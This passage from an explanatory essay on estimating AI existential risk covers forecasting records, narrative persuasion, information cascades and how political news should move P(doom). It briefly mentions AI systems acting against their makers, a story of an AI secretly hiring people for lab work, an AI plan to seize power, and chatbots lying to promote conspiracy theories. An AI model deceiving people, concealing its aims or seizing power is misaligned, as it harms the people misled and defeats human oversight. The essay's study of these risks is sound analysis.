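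N = 2 × (1.645 × standard deviation / F's average advantage)²

where 1.645 is the value that corresponds to 95% certainty. This gives about 2 billion forecasts with the logarithmic score and 2 trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's own figures are lower because they only wanted the order of magnitude and left out the constants.

But the result depends on F and G answering *different* questions. G might score better than F just by getting easier ones, and it takes an enormous number of forecasts for this luck to average out. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, so the luck cancels.

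| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, different questions | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| The same, with the constants included | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| F and G answer the same questions | about 140,000 | about 100,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,400 | about 1,000 |

The last row follows because F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, so an organiser could leave out the rest. In this case, we can detect G's error without comparing G with F. G will have said 1% on all 1,400 questions, which implies about 14 events, but only about seven will happen.

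Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If G says 1% for each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. There would be only a 5% chance of that if 1% were right, so the result would cast serious doubt on G. Someone who says 1 in 10,000 would have to answer about 30,000 such questions before we could doubt them as strongly.

So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an ordinary forecasting record won't reveal such exaggeration, but they go too far when they call it undetectable. The tournament has 38 resolved questions, not thousands, and few events that people usually forecast are so rare. But to find people like G, an organiser could write several hundred questions about freak weather, lottery wins and equipment failures.

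Passing that test still wouldn't show that someone was right about AI. A person could give excellent probabilities for freak weather and still exaggerate or underestimate the dangers of new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with a brilliant record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't believe it, because predicting elections is too different from predicting aliens. This is the reference class problem again, applied to the forecaster's record instead of the event, and having the forecaster answer more questions about lotteries won't solve it.

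### Learning from smaller harms

A better test would use events that resemble an AI catastrophe but happen often enough to be counted. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, two of whom helped to run it, warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasters of existential risk get feedback slowly and that good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

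In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models forecast both large and small disasters. The Financial Times columnist Tim Harford sees an advantage in this approach, because we can observe the smaller losses of money or life from AI accidents and attacks that fall far short of extinction, and they might tell us something about larger ones.

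The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) runs every week. Each model searches the web and gives its probabilities with a short explanation, and the dashboard shows the median of four leading models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, at launch, the median probability of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford gives less than 5% for 2050, perhaps from a later weekly run.

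AIRO also covers epidemics caused by people, cyber incidents, and incidents in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions. An outcome can reach a severity level through deaths, illness or economic damage. One level, for example, is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Forecasters could build a good record on these questions by predicting expensive computer failures in which nobody died. That record would tell us little about their ability to predict deaths.

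Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind. But year after year, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. These errors may be bad luck, since a single surprise about the pace of AI would make many forecasts wrong at once. Alternatively, forecasters usually start from past frequencies and adjust a little, which may not work for a technology that is changing so fast.

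AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected. When each model assumed progress at the upper end of its own predictions, the forecast for a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. It is hard to know how much to trust this factor, because about a year earlier the institute had found that AI models did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its experts also said that a model told to adopt the views of people who expect very rapid progress raises all its AI-related estimates without really working out what would follow.

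Even a perfect record of forecasting small harms would not show that a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk is accurate. Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% chance each year to an AI accident that kills a thousand people, and three such accidents happen over the next thirty years, so both are well calibrated. One thinks 1 in 100 such accidents would grow until it killed everyone, and the other thinks 1 in a million would. Their estimates of the yearly risk of extinction are therefore 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. Three accidents that stopped at a thousand deaths are almost equally likely on either view, so they give little reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

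Forecasts also suggest that a higher estimate for a small AI disaster need not go with a higher estimate for extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters thought a small AI disaster more likely than experts did, but in 2022 superforecasters had thought extinction from AI much less likely than experts did.

A forecaster's record on smaller harms would be most useful for the steps that small and large disasters share. If someone had repeatedly and correctly predicted when AI systems would disobey instructions, or when companies would release them despite warnings, their estimates for the corresponding premises in a model like Carlsmith's would deserve weight. That record would not be evidence of skill in judging his later premises, such as whether the damage would spread until nearly everyone had lost power. Small disasters may also affect the chance of a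 large one. After an accident kills a thousand people, a government may pass laws that prevent the next one, so frequent small harms could go with a lower risk of extinction.

Researchers may be able to test long-range forecasting without waiting until 2100. Astral Codex Ten suggests removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and asking it to forecast what happened next. Such tests are easy to get wrong because information about the outcome can leak into the model. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as one reason to doubt earlier claims that AI matched superforecasters. If researchers could prevent leaks, they might learn whether a model that knew only the world of 1950 could have foreseen the next fifty years of politics and technology. They would learn much less about its extinction forecasts, because humanity survived those fifty years, so a model that put the risk at zero throughout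 would get the best possible score.

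## How being persuaded by a story differs from making an estimate

Many people first name a P(doom) after reading a book or hearing a talk about how AI could kill everyone, and few choose one by comparing forecasters' records. *Narrative persuasion* happens when a story changes what someone believes. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, you have to consider all the ways it could happen and all the ways the world could avoid it, but a story follows a single path. Adding details that fit together makes the story more convincing, even though each one either lowers the probability that the whole story comes true or leaves it unchanged.

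### Why detail persuades

Let A be "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2050" and let B be "the AI first copies itself onto computers around the world". Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) ≤ P(A),

because P(B|A) cannot be greater than 1. People who judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, for an experiment they published the next year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations that year. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more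 probable, but the forecasters' average estimate for it was more than three times as high. They made the same error on a pair of questions about oil.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

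(The averages are geometric means.) No forecaster contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of a question. The two groups' estimates can't both be right, but we don't know where the error lies. Those who read about Poland may have given too much weight to a neat sequence of cause and effect, or those who didn't may have failed to think of anything that would make the superpowers break off relations.

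The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that errors like this largely disappear when people think in frequencies, a claim that *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* examines. Tversky and Kahneman had already seen a similar effect when they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. When other students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. Someone who pictures 100 men can see that one group is part of the other, but estimating existential risk from AI this way would mean picturing 100 versions of this century, which is much harder.

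A story can also seem likely because each of its steps seems likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance. But showing that one scenario is far-fetched doesn't show that P(doom) is low, because P(doom) covers every route to catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of. It could be 20% even if no single detailed story had more than a one in a thousand chance.

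### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke to about 180 people at a public event at Harvard University. He took about 13 minutes to summarise the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

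*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded by outsiders. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

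The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose much more because it can only move a whole range at a time.

| Had heard or read about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
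|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

(One person who had heard nothing before appears only in the bottom row.)

The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their answers also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had known little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But a misleading talk could also make people more confident, so we can't tell from the rise whether they had learned anything.

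The starting figure of 50% is weak evidence of what the public thinks, because these people chose to attend an event about a book with that title. Some may have felt they ought to look more worried afterwards, although the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-authored the study, so he had an interest in the result. The ten experts described themselves as experts, and only two of them changed their answers, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares asked only after the talk how much people had known before it, so someone impressed by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little.

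Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about the arguments gave roughly the same estimates as newcomers. If an hour of these arguments permanently added 12 points to a newcomer's estimate, we might expect the better-informed group to have started higher. The effect may fade, people may later hear good replies, or the newcomers who came may already have been unusually worried. To find out, somebody would have to survey the same people again months later.

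### When an argument is evidence

Someone's P(doom) could reasonably have changed during that hour in March, even though nothing about AI did, because people don't know all the consequences of what they believe. The change would be irrational for an ideal reasoner who already knew all the facts in the talk and everything that followed from them.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will build AI far more capable than people, a 50% chance that its goals will then conflict with ours, and a 50% chance that we will then fail to stop it. The listener has never multiplied these figures and tells a friend that their P(doom) is 2%. If a speaker points out that the three figures imply at least 15%, the listener has a good reason to change something, even though they have learned no new fact about AI. They could raise the 2%, or keep it and lower one of the other three figures,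 but they can't tell from the multiplication which change is right.

Many people, including specialists, have also never come across the main arguments. Among the AI experts Field surveyed, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew little more than the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. An expert who hears a good explanation of it for the first time has learned something relevant, even if they end up disagreeing.

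Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to the content of an argument, not just to pressure from the person making it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers had an AI chatbot talk people out of conspiracy theories under several sets of instructions. The chatbot became much less effective only when it had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When it supplied facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade, belief still fell by 11.6 points.

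The case against updating on a persuasive talk is that the speaker chooses what to tell you. Suppose an able speaker could give a convincing hour-long talk 95% of the time if the danger from AI is great and 80% of the time if it is small. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts out 50% sure that the danger is great should be 54% sure after a convincing talk. If they end up 70% sure, they have treated the speaker's selection as a fair sample of the arguments.

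The listener can also make this allowance before the talk. Someone who expects to leave more worried should either be more worried already or plan to discount what they hear, because a coherent person's current credence equals the average of the credences they expect to hold later. People don't seem to do this on their own. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that the chatbot would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect.

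The Harvard audience may have been reasonable, even though 29 people moved up and only six moved down. They all heard the same talk, and if it was better than they had expected, every one of them could have been right to move up. To tell whether audiences are too easily persuaded, we would need to look at many talks by speakers on both sides. If audiences nearly always moved towards the speaker's view, they would be failing to allow for speakers choosing the arguments that favour their side.

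### Hearing the other side

When a talk changes a listener's estimate, a good test is whether an equally able speaker on the other side would have moved it just as far in the opposite direction. If so, the new estimate mostly reflects which talk they attended.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on conspiracy theories (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant described a theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

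| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary safeguards, free to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary safeguards, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the chatbot was allowed to lie, it increased belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it reduced belief, although a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Participants also thought the chatbot made stronger arguments and gave them more new information when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. So people may feel they have learned a lot when very little of it is true.

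Once the chatbot had to be accurate, it was clearly more persuasive when arguing for the truth. Even then, its mostly accurate claims moved people 4.6 points towards theories that were nearly all false. A fact-checker can catch a false statement about vapour trails but can't look up how a superintelligent machine would behave, so a rule against false statements would probably protect people less in an argument about AI.

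At a public debate in June 2023, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. At the start, 92% of the audience said they were open to changing their minds. The share who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark fell from 67% to 64%, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for the sceptics. However, the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and some people may not have replied. The three-point change could be noise, but the result is consistent with the idea that the arguments of two able sides mostly cancel each other out.

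It may be hard to agree on who counts as an equally able opponent. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) thought that Bengio and Tegmark had by far the stronger arguments, and that their opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, relied on familiar claims, such as that people have always feared new technology. A reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points. One solution is to let each side choose its own speaker.

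Small changes to the presentation can also show how fragile an effect is. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans. In the main poll, people gave a P(doom), read one short argument that AI is dangerous, and gave a P(doom) again. The average rose by about 1.3%. In an earlier version that listed counterarguments below the argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. One of the eleven arguments said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the three worst at raising P(doom). AI Impacts found many of the answers hard to make sense of, and some of the changes may have been random.

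Before a talk, a listener can write down a probability for each step in a model like Carlsmith's. Afterwards, they can check which steps changed and what the speaker said to change them. If their overall estimate has risen by 20 percentage points and they can't name a step that changed, they are probably reacting to the story as a whole. They can also hear the best available opponent before settling on an estimate. The order in which they hear the two sides shouldn't affect their final estimate.

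### Cascades and borrowed numbers

Most people who hear a warning about AI hear it from someone who is repeating it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief can spread this way. We tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. In an *availability cascade*, talking about a danger makes it come to mind more easily, so it seems more plausible and more people talk about it. Some people join in because they assume others know more than they do, and some join in or keep quiet about their doubts to protect their reputations.

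Joining a cascade can be rational. Suppose several people must say in turn whether a technology is dangerous. Each starts at 50% and privately sees one clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first two both say "dangerous". If the third person's clue points to "safe", they have two clues against one, so they say "dangerous" too. Everyone after them does the same, whatever their own clue. After a hundred people have agreed, their agreement still reflects only the first two clues, which support a credence of 84%. There was a 9% chance from the start that both clues would be wrong and everyone would follow them. A listener who treats the hundred opinions as independent will be almost certain without good reason.

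Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that developers built beside a chemical dump. In 1978 local newspapers reported residents' fears about their health, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised a campaign that reached national television. The state moved 239 families. In 1980, after the press reported a study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Scientists later discredited the study, but at the time people who questioned such findings were accused of joining a cover-up. Congress passed a $1.6 billion law to clean up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody had ever proved Love Canal posed a significant risk. They also stress that similar campaigns have often done good by drawing attention to real problems that people had ignored.

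In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His post received more than 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had received 6.1 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggests that a cascade may explain some of the difference, and notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore almost no evidence of whether Coxon was right. Support from colleagues such as Evan Hubinger is better evidence, because they could compare the warning with what they knew of the company.

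Numbers can spread in the same way. Suppose one famous researcher puts P(doom) at 20% and five others, on their own, would each say 2%. The average of the six is 5%. If each of the five hears the famous researcher's figure and moves halfway towards it, they will all say 11%, and a survey of the group will average 12.5%. The survey would seem to show widespread concern, but most of it would come from one person. Pollsters could reduce this problem by asking each person for two figures, one for their independent impression and one for their view with everything considered, as Hinton has given.

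*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that some of this has happened with Yudkowsky. His post "Death with Dignity" strongly affected people who worry about AI, though it contained few substantial arguments, and a similar post by someone else would probably have had much less effect. Newcomers were often unaware of the weaker parts of his record. It is reasonable to defer to someone who knows more than you do, as most of us do with doctors, but nobody has a track record on extinction, so it is hard to know who deserves that deference.

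Deference can also lower an estimate. Of the arguments that AI Impacts tested, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising people's P(doom). It included expert estimates such as 5%, which was below the median participant's starting estimate of 11%. One reader suggested that people had moved towards the experts' number.

### What stories are good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was possible. A story can't make the general outcome more likely, but it can reveal a possibility that a forecaster had left out. The forecasters in Istanbul who judged the chance of a break in diplomatic relations might have made better estimates if they had first heard about an invasion of Poland. If they had then put the chance of an invasion followed by a break at 0.47%, they should have raised their estimate for a break from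 any cause to at least 0.47%.

Suppose someone gives AI a 0.1% chance of killing everyone because a computer program has no hands. They then read a story in which an AI pays people to do laboratory work without telling them its purpose. The story is invented and its details are probably wrong, but it shows that their reason was bad. How much they should change their estimate depends on what the 0.1% already included. If it allowed for routes they hadn't thought of, the story may only be an example of something they had already counted. If they had ruled out every route that required hands, they may need to redo the estimate.

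Stories in which the world survives can also correct an estimate. A person who has read ten detailed accounts of extinction, and none in which an engineer notices something odd and shuts the system down, has considered only some of the possibilities. Tversky and Kahneman warned that relying on scenarios biases people towards expecting a plan to succeed through a series of likely steps rather than fail in one of many unlikely ways. An AI's plan to seize power and a company's plan to keep its AI under control could each fail in dozens of ways that would make a dull story.

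## When political news is evidence about AI risk

Whether AI causes an existential catastrophe depends partly on what governments do, so an election or a treaty can be evidence about the risk. Someone whose P(doom) rises when a government scraps its AI safety rules may be responding to evidence rather than to their mood. But political news can justify only a limited change, and we can work out the limit if the person says how much of their estimate depends on politics.

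### Splitting the estimate

Let D be an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and let G be effective governance of AI. Then

P(D) = P(D|G) × P(G) + P(D|not G) × P(not G).

Someone might put the risk at 5% with effective governance and 15% without it, and think effective governance has a 50% chance. Their P(doom) is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%. If a party that opposes regulating AI wins an election, and this person lowers their probability of effective governance to 20%, their P(doom) rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%.

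| Probability of effective governance | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 0% | 15% |

Even if they lost all hope of effective governance, their estimate would only rise to 15%. If they say 30% the morning after the election, they must also have changed their mind about how dangerous AI is with or without governance, and they need a separate reason for that.

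The size of the change equals the change in P(G) multiplied by the gap between the two conditional figures. In the example the gap is 10 percentage points, so a 30-point fall in P(G) adds three points. A person who thinks governments can do little, and puts the risk at 14% with governance and 15% without, should barely change their estimate after any election. Someone who puts the figures at 1% and 60% should change theirs a lot, because the same fall in P(G) would raise it from about 31% to 48%. A large jump can therefore be reasonable, but only for people who already thought the risk depended almost entirely on governments.

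The fall from 50% to 20% also needs justification. By Bayes' rule, the election result would have to be four times as likely in a world that never gets effective governance as in a world that does. Few elections are that informative, since governments change every few years and other countries also make laws.

The calculation works only if "effective governance" is defined independently of whether a catastrophe happens. If it means "whatever governance prevents a catastrophe", the risk under G is zero by definition and the formula is useless. A better definition would be one people could check, for example that by 2030 both the United States and China can stop a company from releasing an AI system that fails an independent safety test.

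### What political news can change

Politics can also change how fast companies develop AI. A government that wants to beat a rival country might pay for data centres and discourage safety tests that cause delays. Engineers would then have less time to find faults, so the risk without effective governance might rise from 15% to 20%. This can justify an estimate above the ceiling in the table, but anyone who gives one should be able to name the policy and explain how it speeds up development.

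An election provides almost no evidence about how hard it is to make an AI system safe. A new government might pay for more safety research, which would improve the chance that somebody solves the problem in time, but it would not make the problem itself any easier.

When someone's P(doom) changes after political news, we can ask which part of it changed and whether the news is evidence about that part. Political news bears mainly on three of Carlsmith's six premises: whether there are strong incentives to use powerful systems, whether the systems in use do enormous damage, and whether anyone stops the damage from spreading. If bad news made the damage more likely to spread, raising that probability from 40% to 50%, Carlsmith's total would go from 5.1% to 6.4%. If it made all three premises certain, which no election could justify, the total would be 25%. It would reach 38% if a race also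 made it certain that such systems would arrive by 2070. A higher total would require a new view of the technical problem, or of whether humanity losing power would be a catastrophe.

Governments sometimes know things about AI that the public doesn't, so a political decision can be indirect evidence about the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials may have seen something alarming in tests, or they may have wanted to keep an advantage over other countries. The order is therefore weak evidence about AI risk for anyone who doesn't know the reason for it.

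### Why the government acted

The reason for a decision can determine whether good political news should lower or raise P(doom). In a simple example, making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, AI systems cause frightening accidents and governments probably respond. If it is easy, governments mostly don't act.

| | Safety is hard | Safety is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of effective governance | 80% | 20% |
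| Risk with effective governance | 15% | 1% |
| Risk without it | 30% | 2% |

Governance halves the risk in both columns. Yet the overall risk is 12.2% if governments act and 7.6% if they don't, because government action is evidence that safety is hard. Similarly, a house with a fire engine outside is more likely to be damaged than one without, even though firefighters reduce the damage.

If governments act for a reason unrelated to AI, such as an election decided by food prices, their action is not evidence about whether safety is hard. The risk is 8% with effective governance and 16% without it, so the news that governments will act should lower P(doom). A treaty that follows a terrible accident may well reduce the danger too, but people who hear about the accident and the treaty together could reasonably end up more worried than before.

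### Conservation of expected evidence

News that people expected should change their estimates less than news that surprised them. This follows from *conservation of expected evidence*, the rule that a coherent person's present credence equals the average of the credences they expect to hold later. If E is a possible piece of news about a hypothesis H, then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

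The person who starts with a P(doom) of 10% might give each election result a 50% chance. If a bad result would lower their probability of effective governance from 50% to 20%, a good result must raise it to 80%. Their P(doom) would then be 13% after a bad result or 7% after a good one, which averages to the original 10%. But if polls had led them to expect the bad result with 75% probability, that result could lower their probability of effective governance only to 33%, even if a good result would have made such governance certain. Their P(doom) could then rise only to 11.7%. A voter who expected the defeat and still becomes far more worried when it happens either didn't think it through beforehand or is reacting to the experience of seeing it.

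The rule also means that opposite outcomes can't both raise a person's P(doom). In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described trials in which a woman's fear was taken as proof of guilt, and so was her calm. Someone could reason similarly about AI laws, concluding that officials must be terrified of what they have seen if parliament passes one, and that nobody is in control if parliament rejects it. Either inference might be reasonable, but the same person can't consistently make both.

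A rational person can sometimes predict the direction in which their estimate will move. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. They should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise to 100%. They shouldn't raise it in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, which makes the average expected change zero.

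Carlsmith also describes a boat trip, an example suggested by Katja Grace, who runs the survey of AI researchers. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles down the river, and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. You should expect not to see it, in which case your risk will rise to 10%, although you will still expect to survive.

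A person waiting for an AI treaty might be in the same position. If they think there is a 20% chance of a treaty by 2030, and put the risk at 5% with one and 15% without, their P(doom) is 13%. It will probably rise slowly to 15% as the years pass without a treaty. That rise is rational because it balances a 20% chance of an eight-point fall, but the same uneventful years would not justify a rise to 40%.

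Carlsmith points out that large increases are also limited, because you should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that your credence will grow *x* times larger. Someone at 10% today should give themselves at most a one in three chance of ever reaching 30%. The same reasoning applies to people who are waiting for a signal from politicians. A sceptic might say that their P(doom) is 0.1%, but that it would rise to 5% if the US, the UK or the EU restricted the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gives a 50% chance that this will happen by 2030. If the sceptic agrees with that forecast, their P(doom) should already be at least 2.5%.

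Carlsmith found an inconsistency of this kind in his own estimate of 5%. He had given a 65% chance that powerful AI systems would become possible by 2070, which implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he actually saw such a machine, so he raised his estimate. He advises people who find that they were wrong to say so rather than keep an old number for consistency.

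Some jumps in risk estimates after an election may be overdue corrections. The news prompts a person to think carefully about AI for the first time in months, and they notice that their old estimate was too low. They can check by asking whether they would have made the same correction if they had thought as hard the day before the vote. If so, the new estimate may be sound, but the election isn't evidence for it.

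### Estimates that swing back and forth

Carlsmith says his concern varies from day to day. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom seems oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they are thinking about. If politics determines which part that is, an estimate could rise and fall with the news even though the person has learned nothing.

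*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a way to test for this without knowing the right estimate. It measures *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), where *p* is the credence. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero when the person is sure either way. For a coherent person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement beyond that is *excess movement*.

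To prove this, let *p* be today's credence and *q* tomorrow's. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of *q* is *p*, so the average of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². Uncertainty falls on average by p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), which is the same amount. This holds for every later day too, so the total squared movement equals the total fall in uncertainty on average.

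You can check the result with two fair coins. Before the tosses, your credence that both will land heads is 25%, and your uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. Half the time the first coin lands tails, your credence drops to 0%, and your movement is 1/16. Otherwise your credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals your initial uncertainty.

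For someone with a P(doom) of 10%, uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This is also the total movement they should expect before the question is settled, measured as the sum of squared changes. Each swing between 10% and 30% adds 0.2² = 0.04, so three swings add 0.12, more than the expected total. A person who goes from 10% to 30% and back is also exactly as uncertain as when they started. If many people did this repeatedly, we could conclude that they were overreacting.

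We can't conclude this from one person's series of estimates. The expected movement is an average, so even a perfectly rational person will sometimes exceed it, as you would half the time with the coins. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational person who starts at 10% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 1.64. Reaching that total would take about 41 swings between 10% and 30%, and nobody has published that many estimates of P(doom).

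We can detect repeated swings better by adapting a calculation made by a reader of Carlsmith's essay. A coherent person at 10% has at most a one in three chance of reaching 30%. From 30%, they have at most a seven in nine chance of falling back to 10%, because the chance of a fall has to be balanced by the chance of a rise, and their credence can't rise above 100%. The table shows these limits multiplied together.

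| Round trips from 10% to 30% and back | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 1.7% |

Three round trips in someone's P(doom) would be suspicious, but one is unremarkable, and most people who state a P(doom) in public have done so only a few times. Critics may also pick out the most erratic commentators. If each of a hundred commentators had a 7% chance of making two round trips for good reasons, about seven would. Some swings may also come from differences in how interviewers word their questions.

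A steady estimate isn't proof of good judgment either. Someone can repeat "10%" every year without ever reading the news, and Augenblick and Rabin show that it is very hard to prove that one person's estimate moves too little.

Researchers can learn much more by combining many series. Augenblick and Rabin studied over 3,000 forecasters who updated their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty could account for, and those whose probabilities moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large sports betting market, by contrast, movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal. Running the same test on P(doom) would require asking many people the same question at regular intervals for years. It would also require many events, because a hundred people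 reacting to the same election are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

People may be especially prone to overreact to political news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most political news about AI, such as a speech, an appointment or a leaked draft bill, is weak evidence. If the finding applies here, we should expect people to overreact to such news and underreact to rare, strong evidence, such as a treaty with inspections.

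### Estimates that assume nobody intervenes

Two people can seem to disagree about AI risk when only one of them has allowed for what governments might do. In the first example, the risk without effective governance was 15% and the overall risk was 10%. A person who holds both views could give either number when asked for their P(doom). If they said 15% in one interview and 10% in a later one, a journalist might report that their estimate had fallen by a third, even though their views had not changed.

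If an election makes regulation less likely, the overall estimate of risk should rise, but an estimate that assumes no regulation should stay the same unless the election also affects the speed of the AI race. The Harvard audience who heard Nate Soares speak estimated the risk assuming that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so they would have no reason to change their estimate if regulation became more or less likely.

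A survey of 272 experts shows how to separate the risk from AI under a given policy from the chance that governments adopt that policy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports how the experts rated 24 AI risks in two possible futures. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but take no further measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Even in the second future, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Each set of estimates assumes that its future happens. To forecast what will happen, the experts would also have to estimate how likely governments are to take the measures, and an election can change that likelihood.

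The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel is a good model of conditional forecasting, although its scenarios differ in the speed of AI progress, not in governance. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years.

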